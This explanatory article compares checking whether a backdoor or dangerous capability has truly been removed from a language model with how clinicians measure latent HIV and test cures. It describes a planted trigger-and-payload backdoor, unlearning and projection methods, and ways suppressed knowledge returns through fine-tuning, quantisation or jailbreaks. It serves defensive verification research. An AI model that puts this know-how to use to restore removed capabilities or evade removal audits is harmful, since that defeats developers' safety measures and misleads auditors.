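# Verifying that a backdoor or dangerous capability has been removed from an AI model and is not lying dormant

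## Removal, suppression and why a quiet model proves little

Developers sometimes need to remove a backdoor or a dangerous capability from an AI model they have already trained. A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody planted in the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A dangerous capability might be detailed knowledge of how to make a virus spread more easily. Several techniques will stop the unwanted behaviour. Showing that it has gone for good is a separate and harder task, because a model can stop producing an answer while its weights still hold everything needed to produce it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes how researchers recovered supposedly deleted knowledge with further training, and in one case just by changing the format of the questions.

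### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a language model as "a long list of matrices of numbers". Training sets these numbers, called weights, and they change only if somebody trains or edits the model again. When a user sends a prompt, software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer combines its input with its own weights and passes the result on. These intermediate results, called activations, last only as long as that prompt. A fact can therefore be latent, meaning that it is present in the weights but has no visible effect on what the model does in ordinary use or testing.

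Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small dataset. Attackers use it to plant backdoors, and developers use it to remove them. It is also one of the most demanding tests of whether the removal worked. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a review of security in AI-written software, points out that weights cannot be checked entry by entry. Nobody can therefore search them for a fact as they would search a database.

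### Backdoors and dangerous capabilities

Khilar gives a harmless example of a backdoor. A small model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The attacker then adds the phrase "Quartz ledger:" to some of the training examples and changes the target answers in those examples so that the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. The phrase is the trigger, and the agreement it switches on is the payload. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists other possible triggers, including random strings, a writing style and a sentence pattern.

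Testers use two numbers to describe a backdoored model. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the backdoor behaviour, and it is close to 100% for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model still answers correctly. A competent attacker leaves it unchanged, at about 88% in Khilar's models. Both numbers depend on the tester's choices. If the tester counts only one exact sentence as the backdoor behaviour, a model that gives the same wrong reply in slightly different words will seem to have lost its backdoor. Testers can measure the attack success rate only for triggers they already know. Khilar's main test model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 119 trillion different three-token phrases, too many to try.

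Dangerous capabilities usually arise without an attacker. The model learns them from its training text, and no secret phrase switches them on. They can be knowledge (which mutation does what) or skill (finding the flaw in a piece of code), and the usual benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, mostly measures knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Because publishing truly hazardous questions would itself be hazardous, the questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms part of it. The paper reports 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the public dataset. Guessing yields 25%. The models compared in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) score between 58.6% and 78.2%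 on the chemistry questions.

### How developers take things out

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. The forget set is the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the data whose influence should stay. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that this definition of unlearning is too broad. It would reserve the term for cases where the result is close to indistinguishable from a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set, and would call most of what follows suppression, obfuscation, editing or refusal. The broader usage is still more common.

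Refusal training does not remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of dangerous requests answered with refusals, or reward refusals in reinforcement learning. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the refusals, work because the knowledge is still in the model.

Gradient ascent runs training backwards. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the correct text more probable, and gradient ascent on the forget set adjusts them to make it less probable. On its own this tends to damage the whole model, so developers usually combine it with ordinary training on the retain set. The combination goes by the name of gradient difference and minimises

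$$-L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}},$$

where each $L$ is the usual training loss on that set and $\alpha$ fixes how much the retain set counts. Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, is a relative of gradient ascent that puts a bound on the ascent.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's activations on a forbidden topic. The developer picks a layer and trains nearby weights until text on that topic produces activations that point in a random direction, while harmless text produces nearly the same activations as before. Later layers then receive little but noise on the forbidden topic. Li and colleagues published the method, then called CUT, together with WMDP.

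Pruning deletes parts of the network. The developer looks for the neurons or attention heads (the units that carry information between tokens) that contribute most to the behaviour and sets them to zero.

Projecting out a direction is a more targeted edit and requires no training. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, start from the difference between a model's average activations on triggered prompts and on ordinary ones. After some cleaning up, this difference gives a vector $b$ of length one whose direction represents the backdoor. The simplest form of the edit replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W - bb^{\top}W$, so that the matrix's output has no component along $b$. This also weakens refusal, because the backdoor direction overlaps with directions that govern it, so their full method adds corrections. The method requires the developer to know the trigger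 beforehand.

In data filtering, the developer deletes documents on the dangerous subject from the training text before training, so that there is nothing to remove later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with a list of suspicious terms and, in one version, a small classifier that rechecked some of the flagged documents. The filter uses under 1% of the computation that training takes. But a developer who already has an unfiltered model would have to train a new one to benefit, and a filtered model can still use dangerous text that a user supplies in the prompt.

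### Two models that score the same

Removal means that the information or mechanism behind a behaviour is no longer in the weights. Deeb and Roger specify that the cleaned weights should carry no information about what the answer was. Suppression means that the behaviour no longer shows, but the information or mechanism behind it is still in the weights. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) puts a middle level between the two, at which the knowledge is weaker but not entirely gone.

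An invented example shows why scores alone cannot distinguish removal from suppression. A developer trains a model on a made-up catalogue of 200 padlocks, each in one of four colours. No rule connects a padlock's name with its colour, so knowing some entries doesn't help in guessing others. The trained model gets all 200 right. The developer then tries to remove the catalogue in two ways. Model A is retrained from scratch without the catalogue. Model B is the original with its last layer fine-tuned until it answers every question about a padlock with a random colour.

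Both models get about 50 of the 200 questions right, which is what guessing would yield, and rewording the questions makes no difference. Any such test would give similar results for the two models, even though model A never learned the colours and model B has all of them stored one layer below its output.

Next the developer fine-tunes each model on the correct colours of 20 padlocks and then tests it on the remaining 180. Model A learns the 20 but still guesses the rest, so it gets about 45 of the 180 right. In model B, the easiest way for training to get the 20 right is to undo the scrambling in the last layer, which largely undoes it for all the padlocks. Suppose model B now gets 171 of the 180 right. The 20 colours contained no information about the other 180, so the answers must have come from what was already in model B's weights.

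The developer ran a relapse test, which alters the cleaned model, usually by fine-tuning, and checks whether the old behaviour returns. Model A served as the never-trained reference, a comparable model that never learned the behaviour and so shows how fast a model learns it from scratch. Without model A's 45, it would be hard to say how much of the 171 came from the test itself. Model B could be useful again later as a positive control, a case known to contain the behaviour, on which the developer can check that a new test is able to detect it.

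The example is only slightly simpler than real cases. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) deliberately built both kinds of model, using invented people and their birth cities instead of padlocks, and could barely tell them apart by questioning alone. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, 2026) raises the same problem for image classifiers.

There is also a reason to expect model B more often than model A. Most removal methods target the model's outputs or activations and stop when the scores look right. Blocking an answer is usually a smaller change than erasing what produces it, and training tends to make the smaller change. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath. Projection has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues edit layers 12 to 34 and leave the earlier layers unchanged,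 so those layers still compute whatever they computed about the trigger before. They count removal as successful if the model answers a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent. That is a sensible goal, but a thoroughly suppressed backdoor would also meet it.

The meaning of a low WMDP score therefore depends on how the model was trained. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. This is reasonable for a model that has not undergone unlearning, since ordinarily nothing in its training suppressed the right answers. The inference is much weaker after unlearning, because the developer has just trained the model to lower that score. Yoon and colleagues accordingly class WMDP as a measure of suppression, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that a reduced score does not demonstrate complete or robust removal.

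### Who needs the distinction

Suppression can be enough for a company that keeps its weights on its own servers, sells no fine-tuning, and screens inputs and outputs. But Li and colleagues recommend unlearning to such companies because, even after a successful jailbreak, an unlearned model would have no hazardous knowledge to reveal. That argument holds only if the knowledge is gone. A developer who mistakes suppression for removal, and relaxes other safeguards as a result, makes the product less safe than before.

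Buyers of third-party models are in a worse position because they rarely see the training data and do not control what was done to the weights before they received them. Many also fine-tune the model on their own documents, and many compress it to run on cheaper hardware. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when the user stores each weight in only four bits, so a buyer could bring back the old knowledge by compressing the model to save memory.

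An auditor has to vouch for the model to people who cannot examine it. *ServeGuard* (2026), a proposal for proving that an add-on to a model has no hidden channel, observes that an outside audit under a confidentiality agreement only shifts the trust to the auditor. If the auditor's evidence is a low attack success rate on a few thousand prompts, the certificate covers little beyond those prompts. The *Threat Landscape* review asks that removal methods come with evidence of elimination that others can verify.

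Suppression offers very little protection once a model's weights are published, because anyone can download and fine-tune them and the publisher cannot recall the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore holds that a worst-case risk assessment of an open-weight model must include its behaviour after malicious fine-tuning.

A test can also make a successful removal look like a failure. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that a test can itself put knowledge into a model. A developer who mistakes this new knowledge for knowledge that was never removed may discard a clean model or pay for unnecessary retraining.

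### The comparison with HIV

Doctors who treat HIV have faced a similar problem for decades. Antiretroviral drugs reduce the virus in the blood to a level that standard tests can't detect, but in most patients it returns within weeks of stopping the drugs. It comes back from the latent reservoir, which consists of long-lived cells that produce no virus but carry HIV that can still replicate. To find out whether a treatment has cured someone, researchers measure the reservoir in the laboratory. In some studies they also use treatment interruption, stopping the drugs under close supervision to see whether the virus returns. An undetectable blood test is like a model scoring at chance, and treatment interruption is like a relapse test.

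## How clinicians look for hidden HIV and test a cure

HIV survives treatment because it leaves a copy of itself in the patient's cells. The virus mainly infects CD4 T cells, white blood cells that help to organise the immune response. Inside a cell, it copies its genes from RNA into DNA and inserts the DNA, which virologists then call a provirus, into one of the cell's chromosomes. Most infected cells produce new virus and die after about a day, but a few return to a resting state first. Thomas, Ruggiero and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the Success of HIV-1 Cure Strategies*, explain that gene activity in a resting cell is low, so the provirus stays silent and the cell escapes the immune system and the drugs.

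### Why an undetectable viral load is not a cure

Antiretroviral drugs stop HIV from infecting new cells, but they don't affect viral DNA already in a cell's chromosomes. The routine blood test for people on treatment measures viral load, the number of copies of HIV's RNA in a millilitre of blood plasma. The lower detection limit of standard hospital tests is about 20 to 50 copies per millilitre. Resting infected cells release no virus, so they don't add to the count, however many there are.

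Schiffer, Mudd and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and limitations of the passenger hypothesis for HIV reservoir persistence*, estimate that most people on HIV treatment have between 1 million and 100 million cells in the latent reservoir. When they stop the drugs, the virus usually returns to the blood within one to four weeks, at about the level it had before treatment. *The impact of magnitude and duration of plasma viremia* (2025) puts the interval at 16 days for most people.

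The virus rebounds quickly because the reservoir is large, even though each latently infected cell rarely reactivates. Schiffer and colleagues cite an estimate of once every 14 years per cell. At that rate, a reservoir of a million cells would produce about 200 reactivations a day. The drugs stop the virus from those cells from spreading, but after the patient stops taking them, rebound takes only one cell that starts a growing chain of infections.

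Patients also can't wait for the cells to die. In the first seven years of treatment, the amount of virus that laboratories can grow from patients' cells halves about every 44 months. At that rate, going from a million cells to one would take 20 halvings, or about 73 years, and the decline seems to level off after year seven. The reservoir lasts because the cells divide. Each division copies the provirus along with the rest of the cell's DNA, so the number of proviruses can hold steady even if the virus infects no new cells.

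### Total HIV DNA

The simplest way to measure the reservoir is to count HIV DNA. A technician extracts the DNA from a sample of blood cells and runs a polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies one short, chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect. In the droplet digital version, the machine divides the sample into thousands of droplets and counts those that give a signal. The result is given as HIV copies per million cells.

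But most proviruses don't work. HIV makes many mistakes when it copies its RNA into DNA, and Schiffer and colleagues report that 90–98% of the copies in patients have gaps, insertions or mutations that prevent them from replicating. A provirus missing half its genes still tests positive if it contains the short stretch that PCR targets. The total count is therefore 10 to 50 times the number of working proviruses.

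Doctors can't correct the overcount by dividing by a fixed number, because its size varies from patient to patient. *Comparative Analysis of Measures of Viral Reservoirs in HIV-1 Eradication Studies* (Eriksson, Graf and colleagues, 2013) compared eleven ways of measuring the remaining virus in samples from 30 patients on treatment. The standard was the viral outgrowth assay, which detects only virus that can replicate. PCR tests for HIV DNA gave counts at least 100 times higher, and the ratio differed widely between patients. The correlation between the DNA count in ordinary blood cells and the outgrowth result was only 0.20, which is hard to distinguish from zero in a group of that size.

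A total count can also hide a success. Suppose 95% of a patient's proviruses are defective and a new treatment destroys the other 5%. The patient might be cured, but the total would fall by only 5%, and most researchers would conclude that the treatment had done nothing.

The PCR test also occasionally misses live virus. Two of the 30 patients had no detectable HIV DNA in their blood cells, with a detection limit of 2 copies per million cells, but the outgrowth assay produced live virus from both. The stretch of DNA that PCR targets may have mutated in those patients, so the reaction could not copy it.

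### The viral outgrowth assay

The outgrowth assay detects hidden HIV by getting it to multiply. In the procedure Eriksson and colleagues describe, the laboratory isolates the resting CD4 T cells from 120–180 ml of blood, about 28 million cells on average. Technicians put these into wells in smaller and smaller numbers and add a chemical or antibodies to activate them. They also add fresh cells from donors without HIV, so that any virus that comes out has cells to infect and can multiply. After two to three weeks, they test the fluid in each well for p24, an HIV protein.

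The dilutions turn a yes-or-no result into a frequency. If most wells with five million cells produce virus and most wells with one million don't, roughly one cell in every few million carries a provirus that the assay can activate. Laboratories report this as infectious units per million cells. Virus grew from the cells of 29 of the 30 patients, at an average of 0.64 units per million. No virus grew from the remaining patient's cells, even when the laboratory repeated the culture. Eriksson and colleagues reported that result as "below 0.06 units per million" because 0.06 was the lowest frequency they could have detected with the number of cells they tested.

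A positive result is about as good as evidence gets, because the virus has replicated in front of the technician. A negative one is weak. According to Schiffer and colleagues, one round of stimulation fails to activate 90–99% of the proviruses that are able to replicate, so the true number may be 10 to 100 times higher than the assay indicates. Often a provirus responds only after many rounds, and a good share of intact ones don't respond even to the strongest stimulation available. (Part of the hundredfold gap between DNA counts and outgrowth counts is therefore the outgrowth assay's fault.)

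The assay also often can't detect the smaller reservoir that a promising treatment would leave. Eriksson and colleagues calculated that, with ordinary blood samples, most patients would test negative after a treatment that shrank the reservoir about 30-fold, even though someone who began with 10 million infected cells would still have hundreds of thousands. Schiffer and colleagues add that people with small reservoirs often test negative before a trial begins, so researchers can't show an improvement in them.

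### The intact proviral DNA assay

A newer method, the intact proviral DNA assay, is meant to combine the speed of PCR with some of the outgrowth assay's ability to ignore broken virus. It tests for two widely separated stretches of the HIV genome. Lu, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of HIV reservoirs following repeated anti-SARS-CoV-2 vaccination*, note that its designers chose regions that are often damaged in defective proviruses. One is the packaging signal and the other is in the gene for the virus's outer envelope. The assay counts a provirus as intact if it detects both regions on the same piece of DNA, and as defective if it detects only one.

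Two short stretches can't vouch for the whole genome, so a provirus with damage anywhere else passes as intact. Reeves, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of misclassified defective proviruses on HIV reservoir measurements*, expressed the error as

$$I_{\text{observed}} = I_{\text{true}} + fD,$$

where $I$ is the number of intact proviruses, $D$ the number of defective ones and $f$ the share of defective ones that the assay takes for intact. By fitting this model to measurements from patients on treatment for up to 20 years, they estimated $f$ at about 5%.

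Defective proviruses are so common that misreading even 5% of them as intact greatly inflates the intact count. Reeves and colleagues calculate that misread copies made up 27% of that count at the start of the data they used. In a patient with a count of 100 per million cells, 73 would be real and 27 misread. A drug that destroyed all 73 would bring the count down only to 27, and researchers would report a less than fourfold reduction even though no intact proviruses remained. The misread share also grows with time, because intact proviruses slowly disappear during treatment while defective ones hardly do.

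Adding more probes excludes more defective proviruses but can also miss intact ones. Reeves and colleagues used a method that checks four regions and then reads nearly the whole genome. Across their samples, 4,037 proviruses were positive for two probes, 1,044 for three and 98 for four. Some of the proviruses that dropped out were defective, as intended, but others were lost because copying almost the entire genome is inefficient. When they applied both methods to the same samples from ten men, the median was 228 intact copies per million CD4 cells with the two-probe assay and 6 with the stricter method. The true figure is probably between the two.

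A smaller error in the opposite direction makes the count of intact proviruses too low. Extracting DNA from cells can break it, and a break between the two probes makes one intact provirus look like two defective ones. Laboratories estimate how much of the DNA has broken and correct the count.

Even a perfect count of intact proviruses would not show how many can restart an infection. Lu and colleagues point out that some sit in parts of the chromosome where the cell's genes are permanently inactive, and may never become active themselves. The outgrowth assay measures activation but misses most of the proviruses that could activate, while the intact DNA assay does not measure activation.

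### What a blood sample leaves out

All three methods usually use blood samples, but most latently infected cells are in lymph nodes and other lymphatic tissue. Schiffer and colleagues estimate that even a sample from leukapheresis, in which a machine filters white cells out of a much larger volume of blood, probably contains less than a millionth of the HIV DNA in the body. Some people who start treatment very early have no detectable intact HIV DNA, yet the virus returns when they stop. Schiffer and colleagues attribute this to sampling rather than to the assay. They compare it with leukaemia, which often comes back after PCR can no longer detect it.

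Viral load tests can also miss signs of HIV outside the blood. The International AIDS Society's *AIDS 2026 key takeaways* (2026) describes a South African trial that followed 79 adolescents for 16 years after they started treatment as infants. Almost one in five showed signs of an immune response to HIV in the brain and spinal cord, even though their blood tests showed the virus was under control.

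### Stopping the drugs on purpose

No laboratory test can predict what will happen when a patient stops taking HIV drugs, so researchers sometimes interrupt treatment to find out. Leal, Fehér and colleagues (2020), in *Antiretroviral Therapy Interruption (ATI) in HIV-1 Infected Patients*, distinguish two designs. In a monitored pause, the patient restarts the drugs as soon as the virus returns, and the researchers record how long that took. This design is safer and suits treatments that are supposed to shrink the reservoir. In an extended interruption, the patient stays off the drugs for a fixed period, usually 12 or 24 weeks, even if the virus returns, so that researchers can measure the level at which it settles. Some people's immune systems bring the virus under control after an initial surge, but a monitored pause would end too early to detect this.

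Doctors have good reason to be cautious about interrupting treatment. In the early years of combination therapy, some hoped that patients could take regular breaks from the drugs, which were then quite toxic. The SMART trial compared continuous treatment with breaks in more than 5,000 people. Those taking breaks restarted only when their CD4 count fell below 250 cells per microlitre of blood, and their risk of serious illness or death was more than twice that of people treated continuously. Modern interruptions are much shorter, with stricter rules for restarting. Leal and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies in which trials that checked patients at least every two weeks showed no substantial increase in harm.

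The returning virus can still cause fever, rash and swollen glands, and it can develop resistance to drugs. At least two trial participants have infected a sexual partner during an interruption. The test might also make the underlying problem worse by refilling the reservoir. Most evidence on short interruptions is reassuring. In one study of ten people, the reservoir was back to its earlier size 6 to 12 months after they restarted treatment. But in another study, of unusually long interruptions of 48 weeks, patients still had more HIV DNA in their chromosomes two years later than they had before the interruption. Unlike a doctor, an AI developer can run a relapse test on a copy of the model and then delete the copy.

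Leal and colleagues consider interrupting HIV treatment ethical only if the participant understands the risks and researchers have no other efficient way to answer the question. There should also be evidence that the experimental treatment works, so that nobody stops their HIV drugs merely to generate a hypothesis. For details, they rely on recommendations from an expert meeting, published by Julg and colleagues. Participants should have a CD4 count of at least 500, no detectable virus and no other serious illness. The recommendations exclude people with hepatitis B, tuberculosis, serious heart disease, most kinds of past cancer or a past CD4 count below 200, and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding.

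The recommended schedule is a viral load test every week for 12 weeks and every two weeks after that, with a CD4 count every two weeks throughout. Hill, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2016) modeled the infection in *Real-Time Predictions of Reservoir Size and Rebound Time* and showed that with more than two weeks between tests, or a less sensitive test, the virus would almost completely refill the reservoir before anyone detected it.

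Trials agree less about when to restart the drugs. The 2024 review *Enhancing broadly neutralising antibody suppression of HIV by immune modulation and vaccination* reports that some trials restart them after one reading above 1,000 copies per millilitre, while others wait for six such readings a week apart. One expert meeting settled on a viral load above 1,000 for more than four weeks, any single reading above 100,000, or a CD4 count below 350. A low threshold protects the participant but can end the test before the immune system has had time to respond. *The impact of analytical treatment interruptions and trial interventions*, which pooled 13 studies, also found that the criteria varied. This matters when comparing trials, because the same patient could count as a failure in one and a late success in another.

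These rules are for trials with otherwise healthy volunteers. Nearly all the people who have come closest to a cure would have been excluded, if only because they had had cancer. One of them, a man treated in Essen, Germany, also had hepatitis B, and his case shows why the rules exclude people with it. aidsmap's *Two more people cured of HIV after stem cell transplants* (2026) reports that one of his HIV drugs had also been controlling the hepatitis. After he stopped HIV treatment, his HIV did not return, but the hepatitis became active again within 25 days and he later needed a separate drug for it.

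### Patients whose virus came back

The two "Boston patients" had HIV and lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. To treat the lymphoma, doctors gave each of them a transplant of blood-forming stem cells from a donor, which replaces the patient's immune system. Afterwards, standard tests found no HIV RNA, and the reservoir appeared to be at least 100 times smaller than in a typical patient. Both patients stopped taking their HIV drugs. The virus stayed undetectable at first, and many people believed they were cured, but it returned suddenly after about three months in one patient and eight in the other.

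The virus took longer to return in a child in Mississippi, who went 27 months without drugs before it came back. Doctors had started treatment soon after birth, before the reservoir could reach its usual size, and it seemed to be at least 300 times smaller than an adult's. Anyone who had stopped testing after two years would have wrongly concluded that the child was cured.

A smaller reservoir doesn't always mean a longer wait before the virus returns. Hill and colleagues mention another person who started treatment early and had a reservoir about 1,000 times smaller than usual, but whose virus was back after 50 days. Which cell becomes active, and when, depends partly on chance, so the models predict very different waiting times for patients with identical reservoirs. One patient's result therefore can't establish how well a treatment works, and the virus may still return after a few months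 without it.

A relapse isn't always conclusive either. The "Chicago patient" had a stem cell transplant and stopped taking HIV drugs, but the virus returned. He resumed treatment and later stopped again. In March 2025, aidsmap (2025) reported that he had had no detectable virus in the ten months since the second stop, and he now appears on lists of cured people.

### The Berlin and London patients

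Timothy Ray Brown, the "Berlin patient", had HIV and leukaemia and received two stem cell transplants. His doctors chose a donor with two copies of an unusual mutation called CCR5-delta32. Most strains of HIV need a protein called CCR5 on the surface of a cell to enter it, and people with two copies of the mutation have no working version of that protein. Brown's new immune cells were therefore resistant to most strains of HIV. He stopped taking HIV drugs, and the virus never came back. Researchers searched his blood, gut and other tissues for years and found no intact HIV. He had been free of the virus for more than 13 years when he died in 2020.

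Nobody repeated the result for about a decade. The next case was Adam Castillejo, the "London patient", who had Hodgkin lymphoma. He received a single transplant from a donor with two copies of the mutation, without the whole-body radiation that Brown had undergone. *Evidence for HIV-1 cure after CCR5Δ32/Δ32 allogeneic haemopoietic stem-cell transplantation* (Gupta, Peppa and colleagues, 2020) describes the findings up to 30 months after he stopped taking HIV drugs. It is a good model for documenting a negative result because it gives the place, date and sensitivity of almost every test.

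| Sample | Months after stopping drugs | Result | How much the test could have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood plasma | 30 | No HIV RNA | Less than 1 copy per ml |
| Fluid around the brain and spinal cord | 25 | No HIV RNA | Less than 1 copy per ml |
| Semen | 21 | No HIV | Less than 12 copies per ml of fluid, or 10 per million cells |
| Gut (rectum, caecum, colon and small intestine) | 22 | No HIV DNA | Over 150,000 cells tested per sample |
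| CD4 T cells from blood | 28 | No HIV DNA in the cells as a whole; a very faint signal in memory cells | Less than 2.4 copies per million cells as a whole |
| Lymph node from the armpit | 27 | Fragments of HIV DNA; no intact provirus | Less than 0.5 intact copies per million cells |

Two of these samples were available partly by luck. The patient had neurological symptoms that called for a lumbar puncture, and a scan showed an unusually active lymph node, so his doctors had medical reasons to take samples they might not otherwise have taken. Even so, the testing covered some sites thinly. A few hundred thousand cells is a tiny part of a gut, and the team couldn't work out how many cells they had examined in the semen test.

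When signals are this weak, researchers need controls to interpret the result. In each run of the droplet test, Gupta and colleagues included plain water and blood cells from donors without HIV as negative controls, and a laboratory cell line that carries HIV as a positive control. About one in 40 of the HIV-free reactions still produced a single positive droplet, so the team treated any sample with just one positive droplet as negative. Without the controls, they could have mistaken background noise for surviving virus.

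However, the cut-off could miss a real intact provirus. In the memory cells from his blood, the intact DNA assay gave one droplet that was positive for both probes. Either a single intact provirus or an occasional false positive would produce this result. The rule classes it as negative, which is probably right, but no rule could distinguish the two from one droplet.

The lymph node gave a clearer signal. One part of the HIV genome appeared at 33 copies per million cells and another at 26, well above the background. A third part, which a working virus needs, was missing, and the intact DNA assay was negative. Gupta and colleagues call such pieces of HIV DNA, which probably can't produce virus, "fossils". They suggest that one cell with a broken provirus had multiplied while the lymph node was reacting to a different infection. They tried to confirm this by sequencing the DNA, but there was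 too little of it, so they couldn't entirely rule out contamination or a very small amount of intact HIV. Brown's tissues had given similar faint signals.

The patient's T cells provided some indirect evidence. T cells that recognise HIV tend to persist while there is virus to respond to, and at 27 months the team found none. The same blood sample did contain T cells that recognise cytomegalovirus, a common infection he also carried, so the test could detect such cells. His standard HIV antibody test, however, was still positive, probably because some long-lived antibody-producing cells had survived the transplant, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that this test can't serve as a marker of cure.

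They considered this evidence enough to call him cured. A model supported that conclusion, putting the probability of lifelong remission at 98% or more if donor cells had replaced most of his own. They still planned to measure his viral load twice a year until five years after he stopped the drugs, then once a year until ten years after.

### How many people count as cured

In late 2026, the usual count of people cured of HIV is 13. aidsmap gave that number in July, when doctors presented the Essen patient and a man from Kansas City at the International AIDS Conference in Rio de Janeiro, and *I Just Felt It* (Ellerton, 2026) gave the same number in October. All 13 had stem cell transplants, nearly always for a blood cancer. About 41 million people were living with HIV at the end of 2025, according to the German Center for Infection Research's *World AIDS Day 2026* (2026), and for almost all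 of them a transplant would be far more dangerous than staying on HIV drugs.

Ten of the 13 had donors with two copies of the CCR5 mutation. They are Brown, Castillejo and the Chicago, Essen and Kansas City patients, together with patients from Düsseldorf, Marseille, Oslo, Toronto and the City of Hope hospital in California. The other three had at least some donor cells with working CCR5:

- The New York patient received umbilical cord blood with the mutation, mixed with cells from a relative who didn't have it.
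- Thomas Kahlert, the second patient from Berlin, had a donor with one copy, which leaves a cell with some working CCR5. He has one copy himself.
- The Geneva patient had a donor with no copies at all.

The Geneva case is the only one in which the donor lacked the mutation completely. EATG's *Could leronlimab, a CCR5 blocker, be used to facilitate stem-cell transplant cures* (2026) counts all three as cures with cells that have CCR5, which is correct but easy to misread. In aidsmap's *Toronto man cured of HIV after stem cell transplant*, the HIV researcher Sharon Lewin concludes, "It's not all about CCR5-delta-32." Like the Oslo patient, the Geneva patient also took the drug ruxolitinib, which calms the immune system and may have helped to shrink his reservoir.

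The number of cures depends on how long one thinks a patient should stay in remission before being counted. In July the Essen patient had been off the drugs for about 14 months and the Kansas City patient for about 17. The Mississippi child went 27 months before the virus returned. aidsmap says the Essen and Kansas City patients will be the 12th and 13th cures if they stay in remission. The International AIDS Society puts "cured" in quotation marks and prefers "sustained HIV remission".

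The evidence is also stronger for some patients than for others. The Oslo patient had been off treatment for two years by early 2025, and AABB's *‘Oslo Patient’ Shows Long-term HIV Remission Following Stem Cell Transplant* (2026) reports that donor cells had completely replaced his own in the blood, bone marrow and lymphoid tissue of the gut. By July, nobody had taken tissue samples from the Kansas City patient. Unlike the London and Essen patients, he still had T cells that respond to HIV. His doctor, Wissam El Atrouni, thinks leftover fragments of viral protein may be causing the response. Hidden virus could also cause it, and blood tests alone are unlikely to show which is responsible.

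### Eradication and remission

Researchers use "cure" for two outcomes. A sterilising cure, or eradication, leaves no HIV in the body that can replicate. A functional cure, or remission without drugs, may leave some, but it stays under control and does no harm. Thomas and colleagues describe research programmes aimed at each. "Shock and kill" uses drugs to activate latent proviruses so that the infected cells die, which would empty the reservoir. "Block and lock" tries to silence the proviruses so thoroughly that they never become active, which would leave the reservoir in place. Eradication corresponds to removing a backdoor or dangerous capability from an AI model, while a successful block and lock would correspond to suppressing it very durably.

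Treatment interruption can't distinguish between these outcomes. It can show that someone is not cured, as it did in Boston, but a patient whose virus stays away may have no working proviruses, a few that have not yet become active, or many that the immune system is controlling. The difference may hardly matter to the patient while the virus stays away, but it matters more to a researcher who wants to know what the treatment did and to a doctor who has to judge what might bring the virus back.

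The CCR5 mutation makes the result even harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues point out that a transplant could prevent the virus from returning either by destroying the reservoir or by replacing the cells HIV infects with cells it can't enter, so that any surviving virus couldn't spread. Stopping treatment in someone with CCR5-deficient cells tests both at once. If the virus doesn't return, that is weaker evidence of an empty reservoir than it would be in someone whose cells HIV can infect.

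The exceptions are therefore especially informative. The Geneva patient's new immune cells have normal CCR5, so any virus that became active again should have been able to spread. The Essen patient's donor did have two copies of the mutation, but some of his HIV could enter cells through a different protein, CXCR4, which the mutation doesn't block. The virus hasn't come back in either man. The more likely explanation in both cases is that the transplant destroyed most or all of the working virus, though in Essen the test had run for only 14 months.

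## Deciding what to prove and which models to compare

"We removed the backdoor" can mean several things. "Cured" is similarly ambiguous in HIV research, which is partly why researchers disagree about who counts as cured. Deeb and Roger ask anyone who proposes a removal method to state whether the goal is to remove information or to make it harder to access. A tester has to define the claim even more precisely, because it determines which tests to run and which other models to run them on.

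### Four claims, from weak to strong

1. The behaviour does not appear in ordinary use.
2. No prompt brings it out.
3. Restoring it costs as much as teaching it to a model that never had it.
4. The weights hold no information about it.

A tester can check the claim about ordinary use by sampling real prompts and counting how often the behaviour appears. This measures accidental disclosure of dangerous knowledge, but it shows almost nothing about a backdoor, because ordinary users don't type the trigger.

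The claim about prompts covers every possible input, so one successful prompt refutes it, but no number of failures can confirm it. Deeb and Roger cite a case in which RMU held up well against many automated jailbreaks but not against some handwritten ones. A tester who finds no successful prompt can report only that a particular search, of a stated size, found nothing.

The claim about cost depends on a comparison with a never-trained reference. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, a toolkit for testing unlearning, express the comparison as a ratio:

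$$r = \frac{\text{gain of a model retrained without the forget set}}{\text{gain of the cleaned model}}$$

Both gains are increases in score after the same fine-tuning on the forget set. If the retrained model gains 10 points and the cleaned one gains 40, $r$ is 0.25, which suggests that the cleaned model still had much of the knowledge. A value of 1 or more supports the claim that the knowledge was removed. However, some methods train a model to resist fine-tuning, and these could produce a ratio of 1 or more while leaving the knowledge in place.

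### No information in the weights

Deeb and Roger define the strongest claim as

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0.$$

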